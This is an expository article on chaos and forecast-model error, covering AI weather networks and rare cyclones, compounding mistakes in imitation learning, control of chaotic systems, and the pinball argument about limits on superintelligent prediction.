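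Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, disputes the claim that these networks lack the butterfly effect. He reports that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of Typhoon Khanun's zigzagging path in 2023 can be sensitive to small changes in the starting state. This is compatible with the other results. Errors in AI weather models still grow exponentially, as they do in Lorenz's three equations, but smaller errors do not grow faster than larger ones, and sensitivity in one storm's path does not show that they do.

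The omission currently seems harmless for everyday forecasting. Today's starting errors are so large that they grow directly in the large-scale weather patterns, and most AI weather models appear to reproduce that growth well. Selz and Craig say that errors from small scales may matter more in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America.

### Forecasts beyond two weeks

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* treats the missing butterfly effect as a possible strength. The study adjusted GraphCast's starting states at 732 points in time in 2020, which reduced the average ten-day error by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. The study argues that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales, and that fast, small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns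 only weakly. If the effect is that weak, networks lose little by leaving out the small scales.

However, even the 27.5 days fall within the 32 days used for fitting. The result does not show that the real atmosphere would have taken nearly the same path if its clouds had been slightly different, which is what the two-week limit is about. As in the later experiment on weather from 2017, the adjusted states helped Pangu-Weather much less than GraphCast, cutting error at four days by 21% compared with 62%.

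Experiments on the 1996 Lorenz system also suggest that a forecast model that omits the small scales is poorly suited to testing whether those scales limit predictability. Selz and Craig conclude that conventional weather models are more reliable on this question, and the evidence so far supports their conclusion.

### When it is safe to leave things out

An omission is safest when the missing components change much faster than the ones that remain. We can see this by changing the speed of y in the two-variable system. Let y′ = −k(y + 0.2x), so that k is the rate at which y approaches −0.2x. The original system has k = 10. Replacing y with −0.2x predicts that x decays at a rate of 0.100 whatever the value of k, but the full system behaves like this:

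| k | Behaviour of the full system |
|---|---|
| 100 | Decays at a rate of 0.100 |
| 10 | Decays at a rate of 0.102 |
| 1 | Decays at a rate of 0.130 |
| 0.1 | Oscillates forever without decaying |

If the omitted variable y changes much faster than x, the effect of past values of x on y fades too quickly to matter. But if y is as slow as x, that effect lasts long enough to determine how x behaves, so no rule that uses only the present value of x can reproduce the oscillation.

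Many weather models safely leave out sound waves, which are fast and have little effect on the weather. Clouds and eddies are harder to leave out safely because atmospheric motions come in every size, from the smallest eddies to planetary waves. Whatever grid spacing a model uses, the largest motions it leaves out are nearly as slow as the smallest ones it keeps.

It also helps if the missing components contract, meaning that differences in their starting states shrink. In the two-variable system, for example, an unknown starting value of y directly affects x only briefly. If the missing components are chaotic, a closure can at best reproduce their statistics. It helps too if the remaining variables contract, because the closure's errors then stay bounded, as in the earlier example of a system that halves its errors at each step. If the remaining variables are chaotic, even an excellent closure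 only delays the failure of a detailed forecast.

A forecaster can rarely prove that either condition holds, so she has to test the closure by comparing its forecasts with the full system, or with observations, over the whole period she wants to predict. Checking how much of the variance the forecast model retains is not enough, because the model without y retained 96% of the variance and still predicted growth instead of decay.

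A closure that passes can still fail when conditions change. Nabergall and colleagues cite chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds. In the presence of CFCs, the industrial gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, these reactions produce the ozone hole. A forecast model without them could have matched the ozone measurements from before CFCs came into use, but no adjustment to its starting state would have made it predict the hole.

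## How an error confined to rare states reaches ordinary behaviour

A forecast model whose rule is exact in almost every state can still give wrong forecasts most of the time. Errors enter the forecast when the system occasionally passes through one of the few states where the rule fails. If the system amplifies errors, the forecast stays wrong long after the system has returned to ordinary states.

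### One faulty interval

The doubling map is a chaotic rule simple enough to work this out by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 0.4. In symbols,

x → 2x mod 1.

A typical trajectory spends equal time in parts of the range of equal length, and every small error doubles at each step. Because 0.999 and 0.001 behave like neighbours under this rule, we measure distances around a circle, where no two states are more than 0.5 apart.

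Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state exactly. Her model is the doubling map except between 0.700 and 0.701, where its output is too high by 0.01. On a typical trajectory, the model is right on 99.9% of steps, and its mean one-step error is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. The table shows the forecast after the trajectory reaches 0.7004, inside the faulty interval.

| Steps after 0.7004 | True state | Forecast | Distance |
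|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7004 | 0.7004 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4008 | 0.4108 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8016 | 0.8216 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.6032 | 0.6432 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2064 | 0.2864 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.4128 | 0.5728 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.8256 | 0.1456 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.6512 | 0.2912 | 0.36 |

The forecast model is wrong only at the first step here. Every later state is an ordinary one, where the model's rule is exact, but the forecaster is applying that rule to the wrong state. After about six doublings, the forecast and true trajectories are unrelated. They come within 0.1 of each other about a fifth of the time by coincidence, then separate again.

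How long the forecast lasts depends on when the trajectory first enters the interval. Kac's lemma, named after the mathematician Mark Kac, states that the average time between visits to a region is one divided by the fraction of time the system spends there. In a million steps, a typical trajectory visits the faulty interval about 1,000 times, so the gaps between visits average 1,000 steps. The lemma doesn't give the spread of those gaps. But the doubling map scrambles its states so quickly that visits are almost independent, and the chance that the forecast is still right after n steps is therefore about

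e^(−n/1000).

The chance that the trajectory has not yet met the fault is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. In a forecast of 10,000 steps, the trajectory meets the fault about ten times, but the first meeting is enough to make the rest of the forecast useless. On average, this happens after about 1,000 steps.

The location of the interval can also matter. If the fault lay between 0 and 0.001, half of all visits would be followed immediately by another, because any state below 0.0005 is still inside the interval after doubling. The average gap would still be 1,000 steps, as Kac's lemma requires, but the visits would come in clusters about 2,000 steps apart. The chance that the prediction is still right after n steps would then be about e^(−n/2000).

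In a contracting system, the same fault does little harm. For example, suppose a reservoir loses half its water every week and gains that week's rain, which the forecaster knows in advance. Her model is off by 0.01 at certain levels, which the reservoir reaches about one week in 1,000, and is exact at all others. The error halves every week afterwards and falls below 0.0001 in seven weeks, usually long before the reservoir returns to those levels, so the forecast is off by more than 0.0001 in only about 0.7% of weeks.

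### Why the average one-step error misleads

Forecasters often summarise a forecast model's accuracy by its average one-step error. The error recursion for wrong equations shows how little this number can reveal about longer forecasts. Compare the faulty interval with a forecast model of the doubling map that is too high by 0.00001 in every state. If an error of up to 0.1 is acceptable, the results are:

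| Forecast model | Mean one-step error | Mean squared one-step error | Length of a useful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.01 in 0.1% of states | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | About 1,000 steps on average |
| Off by 0.00001 in every state | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 steps |

The two forecast models have the same mean error. The mean squared error, which researchers often use to train neural networks, is a thousand times lower for the model with an error in every state, even though its forecasts fail about 75 times sooner. Concentrating the error in rare states helps because most forecasts finish before they reach those states, but it also means the forecaster gets no warning. She soon learns how far to trust a model with an error in every state, because its forecasts always fail early. With the faulty interval, she may see hundreds of perfect forecasts before one suddenly fails.

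The comparison assumes that the forecaster knows the starting state perfectly, which is never true in practice. Following the doubling map for 1,000 steps would require knowing the starting state to about 300 decimal places. With a starting error of 10⁻⁶, the forecast fails at step 17 even without the model fault, and fewer than 2% of such forecasts enter the faulty interval before then. For a single short forecast of a strongly chaotic system, the rare fault therefore matters little. It matters much more to someone who makes thousands of forecasts, simulates the system for a very long time, or cares specifically about the times when the system enters the rare states.

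### Gates between regimes

The faulty interval hardly changes the long-run statistics. The forecast model sends one step in a thousand to the wrong place, and the doubling map spreads those misplaced states over the whole range within about ten steps. The share of time the forecast spends in any part of the range therefore differs from the true share by at most about one percentage point, so a forecaster who needs only averages could safely use the model for a million steps.

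An error confined to rare states can change ordinary behaviour if those states are a gate, meaning a small region through which the system passes from one kind of behaviour to another. Suppose the weather in an imaginary country is either calm or stormy, and that it switches whenever a hidden number, which follows the doubling map, falls between 0.700 and 0.701. Calm and stormy spells both last 1,000 steps on average, so the weather is calm half the time. Suppose also that a forecast model is exact except that, in calm weather, it switches only when the number falls between 0.700 and 0.7005. When it predicts one step ahead from the real state, it is wrong on only one step in 4,000. But when it runs on its own, its calm spells last twice as long as the real ones, and it predicts calm weather two-thirds of the time. If the model never switched out of calm weather, its one-step predictions would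 still be right 99.95% of the time, but a long forecast would stay calm forever once it became calm.

In Lorenz's 1963 equations, the trajectory crosses between the two wings of the attractor through rarely visited states. This is why a little noise can keep it on one wing for longer, as Palmer observed. The noise in his example is not confined to those states, so it doesn't directly test the effect of an error in rare states, but it does confirm that small disturbances there can change how long the system stays in each regime.

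A system that enters a rare region may never return to its earlier behaviour. For example, the solar system can lose Pluto through a rare close encounter with a star. A forecast model can also contain such a region when the target system does not. In the altered map described earlier, where almost every trajectory settles at 2/3, the wrong rule applies to only a twelfth of the range. Trajectories that enter the trap never leave it, so the long-run statistics depend entirely on that twelfth.

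To judge whether an error confined to rare states matters for long-run averages, a forecaster needs to know what those states lead to, because the share of time the system spends in them isn't enough.

### Forecast models that learn from data

Neural networks are especially likely to have errors in rare states, because they learn from recorded trajectories that contain few examples of those states. Training usually minimises the average error over the records, so a network can achieve a very low average error while learning almost nothing about rare states.

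Lambert and colleagues, whose networks' errors levelled off in stable systems and grew rapidly in unstable ones, also examined where one-step errors occurred. They restarted their networks from the true state at each point along a trajectory so that earlier errors could not build up. In simulated robots, the one-step error fell as the controllers steered the robots toward their targets. They concluded that a network's accuracy reflects its training data, which might not cover the states that matter for the task. In a simple linear system, however, the error did not increase in the parts of the trajectories where they had expected the data to be sparser.

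In experiments from 2022 with small networks, the target system's own dynamics affected long forecasts more than the network's design did. In the linear system, changing the network's depth, layer size or amount of training data had little effect. Random noise in the system raised the error without making it grow faster, and so did adding variables, provided the dynamics stayed equally stable. The dependence on the target system follows from the arithmetic of growing errors, so it also applies to larger networks.

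After an error, the doubling-map forecast was always in an ordinary state where the rule was exact. A trained network that predicts many variables, however, can produce a combination of values that never occurs in the target system or the training data. Its next one-step error may then be larger than any its developers measured, and the one after that may be larger still.

### Imitating an expert

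Researchers first analysed this problem thoroughly in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver, which show almost only the middle of the road. If the program makes a small mistake and drifts toward the edge, it has almost no examples of how to get back, so it is likely to make another mistake.

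Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. They assume that the program's decision differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If the expert's expected total cost over T steps is J(π*), the program's expected cost J(π) satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

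The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and up to T steps may follow, each of which may incur the maximum loss. The growth is quadratic instead of exponential because the loss at each step is at most 1, however far the program has strayed.

The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

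T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + ½.

The same formula applies if one mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, the program gets about 5 of the first 100 answers wrong and about 284 of the first 1,000. If it always received the correct previous item, it would make one mistake in 1,000 answers on average.

Mistakes do less damage when they are easy to correct. Suppose one wrong decision adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u is fixed. But ε must here be the error rate in the states that the program itself reaches, and recordings of the expert do not measure that rate.

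Their remedy, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), collects the missing data. The program attempts the task, an expert marks the right decision for every state it reaches, and the researchers retrain the program on the old and new examples together. After enough rounds, the training data include the states that the program's own mistakes lead to. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. Its main drawback is that an expert must be available throughout, which can be expensive or impossible.

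### Later results on compounding mistakes

The quadratic bound is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which is large when a program gives a very low probability to what the expert did. They assumed that the expert always makes the same decision in the same state, that the program uses one rule at every step, and that its design is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly. For a given number of demonstrations, the bound on how much worse the program can do than the expert then grows only in proportion to T. If the total penalty over a task has a fixed maximum regardless of the task's length, the bound does not depend on T.

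Their experiments supported this. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, programs trained on the same number of demonstrations did no worse on longer tasks, relative to the maximum score. Length also made little difference in a simplified test of text generation, although the results were less clear. The assumption that the program could match the expert exactly is strong, and a program with a permanent fault in some rare state would violate it.

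The errors can be much worse for robots, whose decisions are quantities such as a force or an angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) concluded in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in use can be exponentially larger than the error in training, even if the robot is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Errors disappeared in the reservoir example because the system was contracting and the forecast did not affect it. A robot, however, acts on the program's decisions, so a slightly wrong program can make a stable robot unstable.

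The proof uses two robots, each with its own expert, that the program cannot tell apart using the recordings. Each expert would destabilise the other's robot. Doing nothing would avoid this, since both robots are stable without control, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation built to be difficult in this way, doing nothing or acting at random produced larger errors at first, but smaller errors by the end, than any of the trained programs.

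The result applies only to programs whose decisions vary smoothly with the present state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Ordinary imitation does work if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is another way to include uncommon states in the training data. But if the robot itself is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method relying only on recordings can be guaranteed to keep the error from growing exponentially.

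Robotics researchers often reduce the problem by having the program choose several actions at once, a practice called action chunking. The benefit seems to come from relying on older states, which the latest mistakes have not yet affected, rather than from having fewer decisions to get wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests programs that choose an action at every step, using a state from several steps earlier. These programs make as many decisions as usual and still perform about as well as those that use chunking.

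The paper also proves that the worst-case error can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps without chunking, and as (k+1)^(H/k) with chunks of k actions. Over 40 steps, chunks of eight reduce the growth factor from about a trillion to about 59,000, but the growth is still exponential in the number of steps.

### Weather networks that never saw a strong cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined what a weather forecasting network does in states missing from its training data. They removed the strongest tropical cyclones from that data, trained the network on the rest, and then tested its forecasts of such storms. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

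They used FourCastNet, one of the AI weather models in the previous section, and took training data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. For one version of the training set, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this roughly eliminated Categories 3 to 5, the upper part of the five-point scale for hurricane strength. It also removed a quarter of the data, so for a fair comparison they made another version with a quarter removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

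The results for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour within a day, are typical. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5, with a pressure below 970 hectopascals, although about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. In a later summary of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the pressure in ERA5 as about 960 hectopascals.

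The same happened across all 20 storms. When the forecasts began while a cyclone was still weak, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some success for about a day. As the real pressure approached 988 hectopascals, the limit of their training data, their predicted storms nearly stopped strengthening. When the forecasts began after the cyclone had passed that limit, the networks predicted that it would weaken, back toward strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

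These networks scored about as well as the others for the whole globe, the tropics and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the paths of strong cyclones about equally well. Someone checking only the usual scores would not have noticed that they could not forecast a Category 5 storm. An ensemble would not have helped either, because its members all made the same mistake.

The experiment is strong evidence that average scores can hide a failure in rare states, but it gives no evidence that the failure then spreads to ordinary weather, as the error does in the doubling map. If anything, the similar global scores suggest that the failure had little effect elsewhere during the forecasts. Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of extreme event and one network, which they chose because it takes little compute to train, though they expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness.

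The networks did transfer some knowledge between places. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks could still forecast strengthening storms there, though usually less accurately than networks trained on everything. They did about as well for 3 of 13 western Pacific storms. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics, some with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Low pressure is much more closely tied to strong winds in tropical cyclones than in those storms, which draw their energy from a different source. The training examples had to show similar behaviour, not just a similar value of one variable. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* reports a related success with Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024, which was unprecedented there but resembled events in other regions.

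### Newer tests on rare weather

More recent networks are better, but the evidence on extremes is mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths from 2020 to 2024 better than conventional weather models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026) found that conventional models were better for record-breaking events.

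*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI ensembles with ECMWF's conventional one on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a network from Google DeepMind, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But its peak winds were too weak, and its ensemble misrepresented the uncertainty.

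These results do not contradict the experiment with missing cyclones, because FGN's training data included strong cyclones. They suggest that a network can forecast rare events well in some respects when it has been trained on them. FGN and GenCast also reproduced the usual relation between wind and pressure. On a scale where −1 means the strongest winds always go with the lowest pressure, they scored −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

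Chalumeau and colleagues illustrate how averages can hide errors in rare states such as cyclones, which occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a forecast has equal errors everywhere and its errors inside cyclones double, its global average error rises by only 0.5%. In storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast and another network, FourCastNet 3, had almost the same global score, but GenCast's advantage was a few percentage points larger near cyclones. Even the local score didn't show that, for roughly the first six days, GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

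### Finding and correcting errors in rare states

A tester who checks states at random is unlikely to find a rare fault quickly. After n independent tests of the doubling map, the chance that she has missed the faulty interval is again about e^(−n/1000), so she needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If she already suspects where the fault is, she needs only one test. The same calculation applies to rare behaviour in language models.

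Once developers know which rare states matter, they can give those states more weight in training, but Sun and colleagues point out that this works only for events already in the data. They think it more promising to generate strong cyclones with physical equations and add them to the training set, though fitting such storms into realistic global weather is difficult. The physical equations would play the role of the expert in DAgger, because they can supply the right next step for a state that nobody has recorded. A fast AI weather model could help by identifying which simulations are heading toward an extreme, so that developers can run the slower physical model only on those.

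*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* provides the best evidence so far that better data on rare states can correct the problem. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a network trained on both global weather analyses and a special database of cyclones. The network's path forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later, and it predicts storm strength better than specialised regional models such as HAFS. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use its predictions. It achieves this accuracy with a coarser grid than other global models use, so coarse grids alone do not explain the weak storms in earlier AI forecasts. But the database contains only recorded cyclones, so these results do not establish that the network could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

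## What stays predictable, and what an advanced AI could predict

Chaos rules out forecasts of a system's exact state far ahead, but forecasters can often predict averages, probabilities and the next few steps well. Someone who can also act on the system may be able to keep it in the state they want. How far these methods go matters to the dispute over whether chaos limits what even an extremely intelligent AI could predict, and therefore what it could do.

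### Averages and probabilities

The mean of the logistic map's next 1,000 values typically differs from the long-run average of 0.5 by about 0.011. A forecaster can therefore predict that mean without measuring the starting value, but she could not predict the value at step 25 even if she measured the starting value to within a millionth.

Past the horizon, the average also predicts single values better than a detailed trajectory does. If she predicts 0.5 at every step, her mean squared error is 0.125. If she predicts a realistic trajectory that is uncorrelated with the true one, the error is 0.25, because the forecast's variance adds to the system's. But averages are poor forecasts if the system can settle into more than one kind of behaviour or if conditions are changing.

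An ensemble gives probabilities that depend on the present state, so it is more informative than the long-run average until its members have spread out completely. Palmer describes how disaster relief agencies use these probabilities. They used to wait for a disaster because single forecasts were too unreliable. Now they weigh costs against benefits to choose a threshold probability in advance, and send food, medicine and shelter whenever the forecast probability exceeds it. Suppose early supplies cost £100,000 and save £1 million if a flood comes. Sending them saves money on average when the probability of a flood is above 10%, so the agency should act if 8 of 50 forecasts (16%) predict one, even though a flood is unlikely.

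An ensemble of fifty forecasts is too small to reliably estimate the probability of rare events. About 60% of the time, none of the fifty will include an event whose true probability is 1%. Errors in the model's equations can also make all fifty forecasts wrong at once.

### Correcting the state with new observations

Weather services regularly update their analysis of the atmosphere with new observations, which meteorologists call data assimilation. It stops errors from accumulating indefinitely, as a simple case shows. Suppose errors double at each step and every measurement has a typical error of 0.001. The forecaster averages her forecast and the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. If her estimate has a mean squared error P, one step of forecasting raises it to 4P. Combining the forecast with a measurement whose mean squared error is R gives a new value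 P that satisfies

1/P = 1/(4P) + 1/R,

so P settles at ¾R. Her typical error stays at about 0.00087 for as long as she keeps measuring. At any moment she can forecast about seven steps ahead before the error passes 0.1.

She may not even need to measure every variable. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, suppose she can observe only X, the strength of the overturning, but observes it continuously and exactly. She runs the equations for Y and Z from arbitrary starting values and uses the observed X in both. If her errors in Y and Z are u and v, the equations give

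u′ = −u − Xv and v′ = Xu − bv.

When we calculate how u² + v² changes, the terms containing X cancel, and the remaining terms make the distance √(u² + v²) shrink at least as fast as e^(−t). After 10 time units, her error in the two unseen variables is less than 1/22,000 of its initial size.

Real observations are less complete. Palmer explains that weather observations a few tens of kilometres apart determine the large weather patterns well, but leave errors on scales of a few kilometres close to their maximum size. Assimilation also improves only the estimate of the present state, and each new forecast still loses accuracy at the usual rate.

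### Holding a chaotic system on a chosen orbit

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed a way to make a chaotic system behave regularly with very small nudges. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, cycles that the system would repeat forever if it started exactly on one. The controller chooses one of these orbits, waits until the system comes close to it, and then slightly adjusts one of the system's parameters to push the state back whenever it begins to leave the orbit. The method is powerful because chaotic systems are so sensitive to small changes. Small adjustments have little effect on a system that already follows a stable cycle.

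The logistic map has a simple orbit of this kind at 0.75, which maps to itself. Near that state, each step doubles the distance from 0.75 and reverses its direction. A trajectory that arrives at 0.7505 goes on to 0.7490, 0.7520, 0.7460 and 0.7580. The controller can prevent this by changing the multiplier at each step from 4 to

4 + (32/3)(x − 0.75).

At 0.7505 the new multiplier is 4.0053, and the next state is 0.749998. The adjustment after that is only about 0.00002.

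Suppose the controller can change the multiplier by no more than 0.01. She can then catch the trajectory only when it is within about 0.0009 of 0.75, which takes about 1,450 steps on average from a random start. If she can change the multiplier by up to 0.1, the average wait is about 145 steps. Researchers have often reported that the method is slow to take effect, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks*. Noise can also interrupt control, because with the 0.01 limit a random disturbance larger than about 0.0009 can knock the state out of reach, and she then has to wait again.

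The controller needs much less knowledge than a long-range forecaster. In this example, the method works even if she thinks each step multiplies a small distance by 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2, because any estimate between 1 and 3 makes the distance shrink. According to *Uniformly hyperbolic control theory* (2015), the method's main advantage is that it doesn't require a detailed model of the attractor. The paper lists experiments on turbulent fluids, oscillating chemical reactions, magneto-mechanical oscillators and heart tissue. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies the idea to keeping a spacecraft in orbit near a point where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon balances its motion.

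A related technique, called targeting in *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010), steers a system to a chosen state. In the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, a shift of 0.001 grows to 1.024 in ten steps, which is more than the whole range. A controller can therefore reach any state in ten steps by choosing the right shift of up to 0.001. If she knows the present state to within a millionth, she will arrive within about 0.001 of her target. If she knows it only to within 0.001, she can't tell which shift to choose. Nobody could use a butterfly to direct a storm for the same reason, since a nudge can steer a system only if it is larger than the uncertainty about the system's state.

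### General-purpose forecasters of chaotic systems

Until recently, researchers who wanted a neural network to forecast a chaotic system trained it on that system. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained one network to forecast systems that were not in its training data. They started with 129 known chaotic systems, randomly altered their constants, and coupled them in pairs so that one drove the other. They discarded the results that were not chaotic, which left about 20,000 new systems for training. They then tested the network on 9,300 other systems. For each test, they gave it a stretch of values from one system, and it predicted the values that followed without further training.

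Lai and colleagues found that Panda's short-term forecasts were more accurate than those of the general-purpose forecasters they compared it with, some of them much larger. Panda also did better than Chronos, a general time-series forecaster they had retrained on the same chaotic systems as Panda, on recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits. With the total amount of training data held constant, Panda's errors fell as the number of different systems in the data rose from about 156 to 20,000.

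Panda did less well on long-run statistics. Lai and colleagues used relative entropy, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the distribution of forecast states differed from the true one. Over 512 steps, Panda scored 3.93 and the retrained Chronos 4.72. Over 3,584 steps, Chronos did better, scoring 6.05 to Panda's 6.39. Both gaps are small compared with how much the scores varied between systems. Panda's long forecasts eventually flatten out near the average. Its training rewarded short-term accuracy, and, as in the logistic map, a flat line has a smaller error than a realistic trajectory that has diverged from the true one. Chronos instead repeats patterns from the values it received, so its forecasts keep fluctuating but become periodic.

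A much simpler forecaster makes the conflict between the two goals easier to see. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, stripped down a pretrained network until only two adjustable numbers remained. One further assumption reduces these to a single number α. To forecast from the state x, the program finds the most similar state c in the recording it received, looks up the state c′ that followed it, and predicts

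c′ + α(x − c).

If α is 0, the program copies the recording and must end up in a cycle, because there are only finitely many recorded states to copy. If α is 1.01, two nearby forecasts move 1% further apart at each step while they share the same nearest recorded state, and the forecast can be chaotic.

On 54 chaotic systems, fitting α to minimise the error one step ahead usually gave a value below 1, so the forecasts were not chaotic even though the systems were. Fitting α to match the long-run statistics instead gave a median of about 1.01. The largest Lyapunov exponents of these forecasts had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 for the one-step fit. But the one-step fit predicted the actual values better over intermediate times.

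This tiny program performed about as well as much larger networks, or better, on both kinds of test. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) also reports strong results on a standard collection of chaotic systems from a method that needs no training. Good scores on such collections are therefore weak evidence that a large network has discovered general laws of chaotic motion, because much of the success may come from looking up similar states in the recording.

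Papers on newer networks report further gains. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) describes a forecaster built on a language model that beat nine others over both short and long periods. *ChaosNexus* (2025), trained on artificial chaotic systems, forecast weather data better than other networks did, even when those had trained on up to 473,000 samples from the same source. A change of regime is harder to predict. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), Panda forecast a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles but then got worse, both when the populations were safe and when they were heading for collapse. Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, did worse than Panda.

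None of these networks has removed the prediction horizon, which still grows only with the logarithm of a forecast's accuracy.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this horizon limits any intelligence. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a system could be little better than humans at a task either because the task is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody could do it well. They say predicting a chaotic system is a task of the second kind.

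Their main example is pinball, which Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, simplifies to a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Let each disk have radius R, and let the gap between any two be at least L. If the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b, it strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. Now consider a second ball on a parallel path a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes at an angle that differs by

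dθ = db / (R cos θ),

which is at least db/R. Reflection doubles the difference in direction to 2dθ. By the time the balls have travelled a distance L to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R)db apart.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The table starts from an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Uncertainty in the ball's position |
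|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the uncertainty is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk might miss it. Better equipment does not help much. A launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre makes about 5 bounces predictable, and one 100,000 times as accurate adds only 7 more.

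Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This is true of an atom, but not of something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk. That error would outgrow the disk's radius after about 22 bounces. The width of an atom is still a generous practical limit, because real surfaces are rough and their atoms vibrate. Heninger's argument also still holds, because no amount of thinking could overcome the 22-bounce limit.

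### Skill without long forecasts

Professional pinball players score highly by keeping the ball away from the places where its motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat the shot. Heninger, who describes this technique, also concludes that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics reply that this does not follow, and his own description of professional play is the best evidence against it.

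The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball after the launch. Now suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and push it slightly after each bounce, for example with a magnet. Her error would grow to only about 0.5 mm by the next disk, where she would correct it again, so she could keep the ball bouncing between the disks indefinitely. If she could act only after every third bounce, the error would grow to 12.5 mm. By correcting after every bounce, she could stay within the same 12.5 mm with measurements 25 times less accurate. Faster corrections can therefore make up for poor measurements. This is one reason critics mention fusion reactors, in which fast control systems hold an unstable plasma in place.

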